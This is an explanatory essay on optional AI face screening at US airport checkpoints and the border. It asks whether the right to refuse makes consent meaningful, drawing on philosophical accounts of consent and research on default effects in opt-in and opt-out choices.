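# Optional AI and biometric screening: does the right to refuse make consent meaningful?

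## Optional face scans and other AI screening: how they work and who may refuse

Biometric screening uses a bodily trait, such as a face or a fingerprint, to establish who a person is before letting her through. American airports usually use the face, and artificial intelligence software compares the pictures. Developers train this software on very large sets of paired photographs until it can tell with high accuracy whether two pictures show the same person. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs security checkpoints at US airports, began testing such software in 2017 and started placing it at checkpoints in 2023. TSA calls the scan voluntary because a traveler may decline it and have an officer check her identity by eye. How much the right to decline matters depends a good deal on what the machine does and when a person could stop it.

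### From the document slot to the officer's screen

A traveler with a driver's license books a domestic flight and gives her name, date of birth and sex. Those details go to Secure Flight, the TSA system that checks passengers against parts of the government's terrorist watchlist. On the day of the flight, TSA sends the Secure Flight records for her airport to the checkpoint devices there. *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by the Transportation Security Administration* (2025), a staff report from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, describes in detail what happens next.

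At the podium she slides her license into a slot or lays it on a scanner. In some lanes she hands it to the officer to scan. The device, a second-generation Credential Authentication Technology unit (CAT-2), reads the license, helps the officer check that it is genuine, and searches the day's records for her reservation and the kind of screening she should get.

She then stands where instructed, and a camera photographs her face. Software finds the face, extracts it and converts it into a template, a mathematical representation. It makes a second template from the license photo, compares the two and calculates a similarity score. The device reports a match if the score is above a threshold set by the government, and a non-match if it is below. The whole comparison takes place on the device.

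Setting the threshold is a policy decision. A lower threshold lets more impostors through (false positives), while a higher one rejects more people who are holding their own license (false negatives). An honest traveler will notice only false negatives, which send her to a manual check. In laboratory tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the algorithm TSA uses for this comparison had a false positive rate at or below 0.001 percent and a false negative rate under 1 percent. PCLOB's staff thought that software of this quality can outperform trained people when the light is good and the subject cooperates. This accuracy affects whether accepting the scan is sensible, but not whether the traveler has accepted it.

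The officer now sees both photographs on a screen, along with the match result and any screening instructions from Secure Flight. If the device cannot make a match, the officer compares her face with the license photo by eye and may let her proceed. In routine operation, the device deletes her picture and license data after the comparison, which takes a few seconds. TSA keeps some images temporarily during limited accuracy tests, which it announces with signs.

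Engineers call this kind of comparison face verification, or one-to-one (1:1) matching. The traveler claims an identity by presenting a document, and the software checks her face against that identity alone.

### What happens if she declines

A traveler who does not want to be photographed has to say so. TSA's instruction is "Advise the officer if you do not want your photo taken." The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, has explained that inserting the document into the machine also switches on the camera, as van der Velde reports in *TSA's face scan is two programs* (2026), and DHS tells travelers to speak up before then. The officer should then turn the camera off and compare the traveler's face with the license photo.

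In its fact sheet *Facial Recognition Technology*, TSA promises that travelers may decline a face scan "without recourse", evidently meaning without penalty. It says that declining will not take longer and that travelers who decline will not lose their place in line or face any other negative consequence. TSA does not photograph travelers under 18. Its policy also requires signs in every checkpoint lane saying that travelers may decline, although PCLOB found evidence that practice has not consistently matched the policy.

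If a traveler declines the face scan, the CAT-2 machine still reads her license and looks her up in Secure Flight. She avoids only one live photograph and one software comparison, so she would be mistaken to think she had refused all automated processing.

This kind of arrangement is *opt-out*, meaning that the system scans a person unless she refuses. In an *opt-in* arrangement, it scans her only if she asks. The two differ in their *default*, which is what happens to someone who makes no choice. At the CAT-2, the default is to take the photograph. A traveler who follows the ordinary instructions to insert her document, stand in place and look up will be photographed whether or not she thought of declining.

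Some of TSA's early trials required travelers to opt in and use a dedicated lane. In later trials, TSA put the cameras at standard checkpoints and left it to travelers to opt out when they reached the officer. A checkpoint could also have no default, with each person choosing the camera or the officer before anything happens, a design known as active choice. PCLOB's staff considered whether travelers should affirmatively signal their consent, but left this out of their recommendations, saying the available evidence gave too little basis for including it. They added that omitting an idea did not necessarily mean they disagreed with it.

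### Touchless ID, where the default runs the other way

TSA also runs a face scan, TSA PreCheck Touchless ID, only for travelers who sign up for it. They must belong to PreCheck, the paid program that gives vetted travelers faster screening, or to a similar program. They must also have a valid passport on file in their airline profile. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) listed Alaska, American, Delta, Southwest and United as participating airlines. Travelers opt in through the airline, either in their profile or when they check in.

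Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that runs US border checks, operates a cloud system called the Traveler Verification Service. For each airport and each day, the service assembles a gallery of templates made from passport and enrollment photographs of the people who have opted in and are due to fly. The traveler walks up without showing a document, and a camera sends her picture to the service, which turns it into a template, compares it with the whole gallery and returns the best match above the threshold. In this process, called face identification or one-to-many (1:N) matching, the software identifies the traveler without her first claiming an identity.

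In 2025 a gallery typically held a few thousand people, and PCLOB expected that busy airports might reach tens of thousands. Each additional face is another chance of a wrong match. Government tests of the algorithm behind this service found a false positive rate of 0.3 percent and false negative rates between 0.07 and 4.4 percent, depending on conditions. TSA and CBP delete the images within 24 hours of the scheduled departure. PCLOB's staff also judged that a one-to-many system would be easier than a one-to-one system to adapt to find people of interest. The use that a traveler agrees to could therefore widen later. TSA says it has no plans for galleries of people who have not signed up, but Beth Williams, the board's only member at the time, urged it to explore comparing checkpoint photos with those of known and suspected terrorists.

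Touchless ID starts with much better evidence of agreement than the CAT-2 does. The traveler decides in an app, away from the line, and her mobile boarding pass indicates that she consented. The procedure for the ordinary lane includes no such step. She can still change her mind at the airport by walking to a standard lane, although her template may already be in the gallery.

An opt-in can still become the default for later trips. Under the terms of American Airlines' *TSA PreCheck® Touchless ID*, newer participants stay enrolled until they opt out, so opting in once can cover flights they had not yet planned. Opting out after check-in does not affect the trip in progress.

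### How widespread the scans are

The two programs differ greatly in reach, and their airport counts are easy to mix up. PCLOB reported that, as of April 2025, TSA had more than 2,100 CAT-2 devices with face matching at more than 250 airports. In November 2026, van der Velde quoted a more recent TSA figure of approximately 350 airports, but TSA gives no date for it and may be counting CAT-2 units of every kind. TSA wants to cover all lanes at more than 400 airports, which would take 3,585 devices and, at early 2025 funding levels, would not be complete until fiscal year 2049. Most travelers will encounter face matching far sooner, if they have not already, because most pass through a small number of airports.

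Touchless ID is at 65 airports. It was at 10 in the spring of 2025 and 15 in January 2026, when TSA announced that it would add 50 more, according to Aviation Week's *TSA Expanding Touchless Facial Recognition To 65 Airports*. Some terminals at those airports still lack it, according to The Points Guy. Biometric Update's *TSA targets 400 US airports for biometrics rollout* gives a figure of 238 airports, 14 of them outside the United States, but this is an older count of where CBP compares faces for border purposes and covers neither program.

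During 2026 TSA also began to remove the officer from the ID check. In Charlotte it installed automatic gates in eight PreCheck lanes, where travelers scan their own IDs and have their photos taken, and the gate system compares the two, according to Cudahy's *TSA trials 'e-gates' security setup at major East Coast hub* (2026). Newark got gates around the start of September, but only United passengers who had opted in to Touchless ID could use them, according to Cudahy's *TSA brings new 'e-gates' to Newark* (2026). The same equipment can therefore serve either PreCheck or Touchless ID. Reagan National in Washington has also had a trial, and TSA named Los Angeles as another site in ABC News' *New self-service TSA ID checks at some airports could help save time* (2026). CLEAR, a private company that sells faster access to checkpoints, has its own gates, which began as an opt-in feature for its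 members, according to Nextgov's *TSA, CLEAR rolling out biometric eGates at 3 U.S. airports* (2025), and have since spread to dozens of airports.

The TSA gates save about three seconds per passenger on an identity check that DHS had earlier timed at an average of 22.8 seconds. Both the photo and the gate remain optional. But the official way to decline is to tell an officer, and the appeal of an e-gate is not having to speak to one. Officers stay on hand in the automated lanes, but in practice a person who wants to refuse will probably have to do so earlier, when choosing a lane.

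CBP is moving in a similar direction for Global Entry, its program for speeding vetted travelers through customs. Kimery reported in *CBP seeks walk-through biometric facial comparison at 38 airport terminals* (2026) that the agency wants to replace portals where people must stop and line themselves up with cameras that capture faces in motion. Stopping is a nuisance, but it also gives travelers a chance to refuse.

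### Who may refuse, and where

Travelers can decline a face scan at a TSA checkpoint whether or not they are US citizens. This was still the case at the end of November 2026, when Miller explained the right in *You Don't Have To Let TSA Scan Your Face* (2026). The right rests on agency policy, some of which is unclear. A September 2023 DHS directive gave US citizens a right to opt out of face recognition in most uses outside law enforcement. DHS removed the directive from its website in February 2025 and, when PCLOB asked, would not clarify whether it still applied. David Pekoske, then the head of TSA, had said in 2023 that eventually "we will require biometrics across the board". TSA told PCLOB in February 2025 that it had no current plans to do so.

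At the border, the right to refuse a photograph depends on citizenship. Participation is voluntary for US citizens entering or leaving the country, and CBP commits to discarding their photos within 12 hours of verifying their identity. DHS's *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens* (2025), a final rule published on October 27, 2025 and in force since December 26, 2025, allows the department to photograph every non-citizen at entry and exit. Under the rule, DHS "may require" a photograph, so officers do not have to take one at every crossing. When they do require one, non-citizens, including permanent residents, cannot opt out. Many must also give other biometrics, such as fingerprints, if asked. The rule removed earlier limits that had confined collection at exit to pilot programs at certain ports, and CBP expects to cover all commercial airports and seaports within three to five years.

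A permanent resident flying from New York to London could therefore decline the face scan at the security checkpoint but not the one at the boarding gate an hour later, though the two cameras may look much alike to her. Only the checkpoint scan raises a question about consent, because at the gate the government relies on its legal power and does not need her agreement.

### The same offer elsewhere

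AI screening is presented as optional in many places besides airports. An employer may ask applicants to record an interview for software to score, and offer a conversation with a recruiter to anyone who objects. A clinic may ask a patient whether software can listen to the consultation and draft the notes. A school may use a fingerprint reader in the lunch line or a program that watches pupils through a webcam during a test, and the person who consents may be a parent. A workplace may have staff clock in by face and keep a card reader for those who prefer it. These cases differ more in the position of the person deciding than in the technology. An applicant wants a job from the employer who is asking, and an employee will have to see the same manager again the next day. A traveler will probably never meet the officer again but has a plane to catch.

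In each of these settings, the organization has a policy that lets people refuse. This right is a *nominal option*, meaning that it exists on paper whether or not anyone knows about it or can use it. One traveler reads the sign, thinks it over and steps up to the camera because she does not mind the scan. The woman behind her steps up because she never saw a sign and assumes the photograph is compulsory. An officer watching the line could not tell them apart, and TSA describes the scan as voluntary in both cases. What must be true of an option before using the system counts as agreeing to it?

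## What makes agreement count as consent

Consent changes what other people may do. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd called it "moral magic" because it can turn a trespass into a dinner party. In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) borrows her phrase and explains that organizations that collect personal data value consent so highly because it makes legitimate what would otherwise be wrong or illegal. A traveler who validly consents to being photographed at an airport checkpoint permits the photograph. If she merely acquiesces, going along without authorizing anything, the photograph needs another justification.

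Philosophers and lawyers have explained in some detail how consent differs from acquiescence, though they do not entirely agree. The distinction matters more as consent is used more widely. Levinson and Pozen (2026) write in *Disconsents* that American law increasingly relies on consent, while doubts grow about whether consent has the moral force the law assumes.

### Authorizing and going along

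In an influential account from medical ethics, *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) define informed consent as an act by which a patient or research subject intentionally authorizes a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. Authorizing requires more than submitting. A patient may submit to a doctor's order without giving permission, much as a child submits to a spanking from the school principal. To authorize something, a person uses her own right over the matter to let someone else proceed, and she accepts some responsibility for the result. She must also understand that she is doing this.

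A traveler who looks into the camera because an officer told her to stand there has not authorized the photograph in this sense. She may know that the camera is taking her picture, but she does not realize that the picture depends on her permission.

In other respects the standard is fairly relaxed. It requires substantial understanding, not complete understanding, and no one has to disclose anything. A physician who undergoes a familiar procedure can give informed consent without hearing an explanation. Likewise, a frequent flier who read about the face scan last year can consent in a lane that has no sign. Posting a sign does not inform a traveler who never sees it. Faden and Beauchamp reserve the term "informed consent" for medicine and research, but their analysis of authorization applies reasonably well to a checkpoint.

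They also identify a second, institutional meaning of informed consent, in which a person has consented if the procedure followed the applicable rules, regardless of what she was thinking. A North Carolina statute they discuss treated a signed form as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the actual patient did not. Institutions favor such rules because they can check compliance. TSA's requirement of a sign in every lane is a rule of this type, since an inspector can count the signs even though he can't tell how many travelers understood that they had a choice.

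Faden and Beauchamp argue that policymakers should judge consent rules by how closely they track real authorization. They compare sets of rules with each other rather than against a fixed pass mark, such as 70 or 80 percent. Other things being equal, the better set produces more real authorizations, counts fewer people as consenting when they authorized nothing, and excludes fewer people who did authorize. An opt-out checkpoint treats silence as a yes, so it excludes almost no willing traveler but also counts anyone who did not know they could refuse.

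### An acceptable alternative

Even a traveler who understands the choice may not have a real one. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an autonomous life requires an adequate range of options and independence from coercion and manipulation, according to Philopedia's *The Morality of Freedom*, a summary of his 1986 book. Raz meant the options from which people build their lives, so one identity check will hardly decide whether a traveler is autonomous. His requirement of independence applies more directly, because a second route through the checkpoint is of little use to a traveler if the staff steer her away from it.

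Serena Olsaretti's test applies more easily to a single decision. In *The Concept of Voluntariness*, she holds that people are responsible for their choices only if those choices are voluntary. A choice is voluntary unless the person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. Olsaretti measures acceptability by an objective standard of well-being, so disliking an option is not enough to make it unacceptable. Bornschein quotes a more exact version from Olsaretti's earlier book, on which a choice is non-voluntary if and only if the person makes it because the alternatives she believes she has are unacceptable. Whether those alternatives are acceptable still depends on the objective standard.

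This definition separates cases that look the same from the outside. A traveler who likes the scan and would have picked it anyway acts voluntarily, even at an airport that offers nothing else. Another traveler agrees to the scan only because she thinks that refusing means missing her flight. If missing it would do her serious harm, her choice is non-voluntary, even though the officer would have checked her license by eye and let her through. The manual check is an acceptable alternative, but it cannot affect her decision because she does not know about it.

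Olsaretti then asks whether every kind of belief should count this way or only some. It would be harsh to blame TSA for every mistaken fear a traveler brings to the airport, but much less so if she is mistaken because a sign was missing or an officer told her the photograph was required.

### When silence is an answer

A traveler who accepts the scan usually says nothing, so the checkpoint depends on what philosophers call tacit consent. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, explains it with a board meeting. The chairman announces that next week's meeting will take place on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks, "Any objections?" Nobody speaks. The members have now consented as fully as if they had all said yes, and they have an obligation to come on Tuesday. Simmons sets five conditions for reading silence in this way:

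1. The situation clearly calls for consent, and the person is aware of this.
2. She has a definite and reasonable period in which to object, and she knows how to do it.
3. She can tell when that period ends.
4. The way of objecting is reasonable and reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for her.

The board members know they have a choice because the chairman asks them. At a CAT-2, the standard TSA device, the officer does not have to ask anything. The traveler hears or sees a series of instructions, most of them compulsory, and has to work out from a sign that one is optional. A traveler who misses the sign fails Simmons's first condition, so her silence is not evidence that she consents.

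Reading the sign may not be enough either. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, an online commentary, recounts the example of a park with a notice saying that everyone who enters must follow certain rules. A visitor who walks in past the notice typically intends to enjoy the park, not to take on an obligation. For Raz, behavior counts as consent only if the person believes that it will change what someone else may do, that it will do so because she acts with this belief, and that observers will understand it that way. A traveler slides her license into the slot because she wants to reach her gate. If she has read and understood the sign, she may also mean to permit the photograph, but inserting the license does not prove that she does.

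Travelers have little time to object, and it is hard to tell when that time ends. It ends when the license goes into the machine or, in lanes where the officer scans it, when the traveler hands it over. A traveler who reads a sign while waiting in line may have several minutes to decide, but one who first notices the camera at the podium may have a few seconds. Neither is likely to guess that inserting the license ends the chance to object unless somebody explains it, so a traveler might stay silent because she thinks she can still object later. Of Simmons's conditions, the third is probably the one that the ordinary procedure meets least well.

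Objecting is easy by Simmons's standards. In his examples of unreasonable methods, a board member must cut off his arm or turn a back handspring to register dissent. A traveler only has to say one sentence to an officer, although this is harder for someone who speaks little English or is standing at an automatic gate. Simmons also says that silence would still count as consent if the board member were merely nervous about talking to the chairman. On his account, a traveler who understands the choice but keeps quiet out of shyness has consented.

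The official consequences of refusing are also minor. If officers keep TSA's promise of no penalty, the traveler has little ground for complaint under Simmons's fifth condition. That condition concerns the consequences of dissent, while Olsaretti's definition depends on the alternatives the person believes she has, so the two accounts can differ over a traveler who wrongly expects to miss her flight if she refuses. In a later encyclopedia entry, Simmons (1998, *Forms and conditions*) adds that binding consent must not come from undue influence, exploitation or an unfair bargaining advantage. These added conditions matter more for a job applicant, who may reasonably doubt that an employer will treat a refusal as neutral.

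A traveler does not consent to a scan just by deciding to fly, though an argument like John Locke's about government might suggest that she does. Locke claimed that anyone who uses a country's highways tacitly consents to its authority. Simmons rejects this because people can do such things without intending to consent to anything. David Hume had objected that one might as well say that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule by staying aboard, when the alternative is to jump into the sea. Giving up a flight is much less drastic, so a traveler could, in principle, consent through a formal choice at booking, but not by buying a ticket from an airline that never mentions the scan.

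### Requests that come too often

Simmons's board members had one question to consider and no reason to hurry, whereas people who use digital services face a steady stream of requests about matters they can barely picture. In *The Pathologies of Digital Consent*, Richards and Hartzog (2019) argue that consent works best when people rarely have to choose, can easily imagine the possible harms, and have a reason to take the decision seriously. The further a request falls short of these conditions, the more suspect the consent. They call the resulting defects unwitting, coerced and incapacitated consent.

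The checkpoint gets a mixed result. Most people do not fly every week, so the request is fairly rare, at least until more gates and counters have cameras. The harm is hard to picture because a single comparison followed by deletion seems trivial, and the more serious worries concern what the government might do with the system later. A traveler with a plane to catch also has a strong reason to decide quickly. The most likely defect here is unwitting consent. Richards and Hartzog still say that consent should keep its prominent place in the law generally.

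Solove is more pessimistic and thinks most consent to the use of personal data is a fiction. Under the American "notice-and-choice" approach, an organization posts a notice and treats people who do not opt out as having agreed, but he writes that inaction "signifies nothing." Opting in is better, but reformers tend to overlook that people click "accept" to make a cookie banner disappear, which gives the company a record of express consent that may embolden it to do more with their data.

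Solove proposes treating consent as a matter of degree rather than all or nothing. Most privacy consent would count as "murky consent", which gives an organization only a weak and limited license. The organization would have to obtain consent by a method suited to the risk, respect people's reasonable expectations, put their interests ahead of its own, and avoid unreasonable risks to them or to society. Notice-and-choice might be acceptable where the risk is low, while riskier uses would call for an opt-in or measures that slow people down. Solove applies this to public bodies as well as companies.

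On this view, a CAT-2 photograph that the device deletes within seconds might need only a sign and an opt-out. The same photograph would need a new justification if TSA began comparing it with pictures of suspects, because a traveler who agreed to an identity check would not reasonably expect that. Touchless ID raises a different difficulty, because a traveler who stays enrolled for future flights has made one careful decision that covers many occasions she has not thought about. Solove describes a similar problem with an American law that once required consent each time a company disclosed which video a customer had watched. After Netflix lobbied for a change, Congress let a single consent cover two years of viewing, and people could forget that it included videos they would rather keep private.

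In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026) think it is too soon to settle for this approach. They propose a standard of "demonstrably informed consent", under which whoever designs the request must produce reliable evidence of actual consent, based on what the person intended and understood. The checkpoint is a promising place to apply this standard. Much of Solove's pessimism rests on the thousands of organizations that ask for data and on uses that even experts cannot foresee, but a TSA officer asks one question about one photograph and can offer a manual check on the spot. If real consent cannot be obtained there, it is hard to see where else in everyday life an organization could obtain it.

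### Three arguments that consent matters less

Many travelers do not mind the scan, but that does not mean they have consented to it. Simmons distinguishes an attitude of approval from an act of consent. A traveler's relaxed manner may show that she would have said yes, but not that she did. Similarly, someone who borrows a neighbor's car without asking takes a decision that belonged to the owner, even if the owner would gladly have lent it. The wrong to a truly indifferent traveler is slight, and asking everyone takes time and attention. Faden and Beauchamp leave open whether minimal-risk medical procedures need any consent rule at all. But that would be a reason to do without consent, not to claim that the traveler gave it. The officer also cannot tell who is indifferent, because the people who would have refused, had they known, are standing just as quietly in the same line.

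Public authority poses a more serious challenge. Governments require many things without asking each person's permission, and Estlund, in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, points out that moral obligations can "simply befall us." Raz thought that an authority is typically justified if people follow the reasons that apply to them better by obeying it than by relying on their own judgment. Aviation security seems to be a good example, because passengers cannot vet one another. Simmons also discusses a principle of fair play, developed by H.L.A. Hart and John Rawls, that people who accept the benefits of a cooperative scheme should bear their share of its burdens. Every passenger benefits from the checks on the others. If the state may insist on screening, then letting travelers decline the camera is a courtesy, and it makes little sense to hold their consent to the standards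 used for surgery.

This argument is good for identity checks in general but weaker for the face scan, because TSA accepts a manual comparison in its place. A traveler who shows her license to an officer has done her part in the scheme. To require the camera on grounds of authority, the government would have to show why the manual check is not good enough, and it has not needed to do so while the scan remains optional. Those who see the option as a courtesy could reply that strict demands might lead an agency to withdraw it. That is a real risk, but an agency that relies on its authority should say so openly, as DHS does when it photographs non-citizens at the border. It should not also cite travelers' cooperation as proof that they agreed. Even if the government had no duty to offer an option, the option should work as the government describes it.

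The last argument raises the opposite worry, that consent permits too much. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, describe how the retailer Target learned to predict pregnancy. Its analysts studied customers who had used the baby shower registry, found the purchases that set them apart, and looked for the same pattern among everyone else. The women on the registry had volunteered information that helped Target infer the pregnancies of customers who had not disclosed them. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority". No individual's consent, however well informed, could authorize that effect on other people.

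A one-to-one comparison that ends in deletion does not produce such inferences, so the worry about face scans is different. Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan (2024) argue in *Privacy Nicks* that small exposures, including face scans for boarding flights, gradually condition a society to being watched. Selinger and Hartzog (2019) conclude in *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance* that nobody can validly consent to face surveillance, because the risks are too opaque and individual permission conflicts with a collective interest in remaining obscure. They are skeptical of consent as a justification even for face verification, the kind of matching the CAT-2 performs.

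How far the collective argument applies depends on whether scans at checkpoints will make people more willing to accept cameras that track them in the street. If they do, each traveler's agreement harms others. If people treat the two separately, the objection to a brief identity check is much weaker. Either way, the argument supports limits on what the government may offer, but it does not make individual consent worthless. Barocas and Nissenbaum make the same point by comparing medicine, where a review board has already judged a study's risks acceptable before any patient sees a consent form. The patient can still say no, but the board's review also protects her.

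### Five questions for the evidence

These accounts disagree about how much pressure or ignorance is too much, but they point to much the same facts. To find out whether an option makes consent meaningful in practice, five questions need separate answers:

1. Did people know that they had a choice, and did they know it in time to use it?
2. Could they refuse at little cost in time, effort or embarrassment?
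3. Did they feel able to refuse? A person may know that refusing is quick and still be unwilling to contradict an officer. Simmons would discount ordinary nervousness, so it matters how strong the pressure is.
4. When someone refused, did the staff honor it?
5. Was what people were told true? A traveler who agreed to a photograph because TSA said it would delete the image has not agreed to a photograph that TSA keeps.

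A good answer to one of these questions cannot make up for a bad answer to another. An airport could post a clear sign in every lane but have officers who argue with anyone who declines. Or its officers could courteously honor every refusal, but hardly anyone would refuse if the sign went unnoticed.

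## Experiments on defaults, effort and the wording of choices

Even if every traveler at an airport read the sign saying the face scan is optional, very few might decline it. Psychologists and economists have repeatedly found that people tend to keep the default option, even when they know about the alternative and could switch immediately. If travelers behave the same way at checkpoints, a low number of refusals is weak evidence that they wanted to be photographed.

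### Why people stay with a default

*Defaults and Donation Decisions* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2004) gives three reasons why a default can change what people choose. The simplest is effort. Someone who wants to leave a default may have to fill out a form, find a stamp or make up her mind about something unpleasant, and she avoids all of that by keeping the default. At a CAT-2, opting out takes one sentence to an officer, plus the attention needed to notice the sign and think about it.

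People may also read a default as a recommendation, assuming that whoever set it had a reason and wants them to keep it. A traveler may suppose that TSA photographs everyone because doing so makes flying safer, and accept the photograph for that reason.

The last explanation is that people measure gains and losses from their current position. Psychologists have found that a loss weighs more heavily than an equal gain, a tendency called loss aversion. Johnson and Goldstein's respondents often said that becoming an organ donor would bring them satisfaction, but they also pictured a body that was no longer intact. Someone who is not yet a donor would lose the intact body by becoming one, and a donor would lose the satisfaction by withdrawing, so both are inclined to stay as they are. A traveler in an opt-out lane could likewise give more weight to the quick passage she thinks she would lose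 by declining than to the privacy she would gain.

Whether accepting a default counts as consent depends partly on why the person accepted it. A traveler who takes the default as advice and decides to follow it can still authorize the photograph, just as a patient can authorize treatment by following a doctor's suggestion. It is harder to say that a traveler authorized the photograph if they never made a decision because deciding was a nuisance.

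### The organ-donation experiment

Johnson and Goldstein tested defaults in an online experiment first published in 2003. They asked 161 people whether they would be organ donors. Some had to imagine that they had just moved to a state where people are donors only if they sign up, and could confirm or change that status. Others imagined a state where everyone is a donor unless they decline. The rest had no default and had to choose. Everyone could change the answer with a click, so effort can explain very little of any difference between the groups.

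Under the opt-in default, 42 percent agreed to be donors, compared with 82 percent under the opt-out default. Among those who had to choose without a default, 79 percent agreed, which did not differ significantly from the opt-out result.

Suppose that nobody agrees only because the default is to refuse, or refuses only because the default is to agree. Then the 42 percent who agreed under opt-in would agree under either default, the 18 percent who refused under opt-out would refuse under either, and the other 40 percent would follow the default.

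| Group | Share | Under opt-in | Under opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree either way | 42% | Agree | Agree |
| Refuse either way | 18% | Refuse | Refuse |
| Follow the default | 40% | Refuse | Agree |

If some people react against defaults, the share who follow them must exceed 40 percent by the same number of percentage points, because the two groups cancel out in the totals.

We can estimate from the 79 percent what the followers would choose for themselves. If the people in the top two rows answer the same way when there is no default, then 37 of the 40 followers agree when they have to choose, and 3 refuse. In that case, the opt-out default recorded the choice that nearly all of them would have made, while the opt-in default recorded the same people as refusing something they would have accepted.

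If Johnson and Goldstein divided the participants evenly, each version had only about 54 people, so any of these percentages could easily be off by ten points. The result also depends on the subject, since most Americans approve of organ donation. Suppose an airport ran the same experiment with face scans and again found that 42 percent agreed under opt-in and 82 percent under opt-out, but only 45 percent agreed when they had to choose. The opt-out default would then have led 37 percent of travelers to accept a scan they would have refused. An airport that records only how many people accept under opt-out cannot tell how many would have agreed if they had to choose.

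Even if nearly all the followers would have said yes, that would be approval in Simmons's sense, and not yet consent.

Johnson and Goldstein point out that either default will misclassify some people. An opt-in rule misses willing donors, and patients may die waiting for an organ, while an opt-out rule may count someone as a donor against her wishes. At a checkpoint, an opt-in rule that misses a willing traveler does much less harm, because an officer can check her license and she still catches her flight. The case for an opt-out rule in organ donation rests on the lives it might save, and a face scan with a manual alternative has no comparable benefit to offset the mistakes.

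Requiring everyone to choose has drawbacks too. When Virginia required people to state whether they wanted to be organ donors, more than 24 percent refused to report a preference. At a checkpoint that required a choice, some travelers would shrug or say they don't care. The officer would need a rule for them, and that rule would be a default.

### Defaults with money and organs at stake

Participants in an online experiment have little reason to care about a hypothetical answer, so it helps to look at real decisions for which governments and employers have changed the default. Johnson and Goldstein describe how New Jersey and Pennsylvania let drivers choose between a cheaper insurance policy that limited their right to sue for pain and suffering and a more expensive one that kept the full right. New Jersey made the limited policy the default, and 79 percent of drivers kept it. In Pennsylvania,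 where the default was the full right to sue, 70 percent kept that policy.

Drivers in the two states may differ in other ways, but an experiment in which researchers assigned the defaults found the same tendency. In it, 53 percent chose the full right to sue when it was the default, and 23 percent chose it when it was not. By the arithmetic above, about 30 percent followed the default.

Changing the default had a larger effect on retirement saving. When one firm raised its default contribution from nothing to 3 percent of pay, the share of new employees who saved anything rose from 31 to 86 percent. The new default also had an unwanted effect, as fewer employees chose to save more than 3 percent. Some of those who stayed at 3 percent would probably have chosen a higher figure under the old default.

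European countries differ even more in how many people they count as organ donors. Johnson and Goldstein compared countries where people must sign up with countries that presume consent unless a person objects. The two groups' rates did not overlap and were nearly 60 percentage points apart. The Netherlands, then an opt-in country with 15.8 million people, mailed more than 12 million letters asking people to register, and the rate did not change. Johnson and Goldstein think the gap was wider than in their online experiment because people had to fill out forms, make phone calls or send mail to change their status.

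Actual donations differed much less. After adjusting for religion, education and transplant facilities, Johnson and Goldstein estimated 16.4 donors per million people with an opt-out default and 14.1 with an opt-in default, a difference of about 16 percent. A donation can depend on the family's agreement as well as on the register. A later field review, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), found that presumed consent is only one of many factors that determine how many organs people donate.

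The contrast is a reason to be cautious about official consent figures. An opt-out register counts everyone who has never objected, including people who have never thought about donation, and its consent rate can approach 100 percent for that reason alone. An airport could report a similarly high rate by counting every scan that wasn't declined as consent.

### How large the effect usually is

The most thorough attempt to measure the average effect of a default is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets comparing opt-out with opt-in, with 73,675 participants. The average effect was a Cohen's d of 0.68, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations, and 0.2 is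 conventionally small and 0.8 large. In the 38 datasets where people made a yes-or-no choice, an opt-out default raised agreement by about 27 percentage points on average.

The results behind that average vary widely. Defaults had a significant effect in the expected direction in 46 of the 58 datasets, no significant effect in ten, and the reverse effect in two. They worked better for consumer purchases and less well for environmental choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that this is because people hold firmer preferences about the environment. It isn't clear which of the two a face scan resembles. Travelers with settled views on government cameras will probably resist the default more than those who have never considered the matter.

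Two trained coders also rated how strongly each of the three explanations applied to each study's design. Defaults had stronger effects when people could read them as a recommendation or as the existing state of affairs. Greater effort to switch made no detectable difference. Effort may still matter, because the studies hardly varied it and the coders were inferring what participants thought from descriptions of the experiments. In real institutions, the effort required varies a great deal. In Chile, people could at first decline to be organ donors by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later they needed a notarized statement.

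Jachimowicz and colleagues mention evidence that defaults influence people less when they distrust whoever set them. At an airport, the default would then mostly sway travelers who trust TSA, while those who distrust it would be more likely to decline. The people who decline would therefore be a poor guide to what the rest would say if someone asked them.

The meta-analysis excluded comparisons with active choice, even when a study had included them. This is a serious gap for questions of consent. The meta-analysis can show how many people a default moves, but unlike the 79 percent figure, it can't show whether the default moves them away from what they would have chosen.

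### The dispute over nudges

Defaults are the best-known example of a nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves all the options open. Other examples are reminders and clearer labels. Researchers have recently argued over whether nudges work at all, which affects how much we can rely on the figures for defaults.

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. Defaults had a larger average effect, at 0.62. But the smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which is a common sign of publication bias. Small studies often go unpublished unless they happen to find a large effect.

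Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalyzed the data with statistical models that try to account for the missing studies. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a decision, which include defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. They judged the evidence for this category undecided. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate was 0.23.

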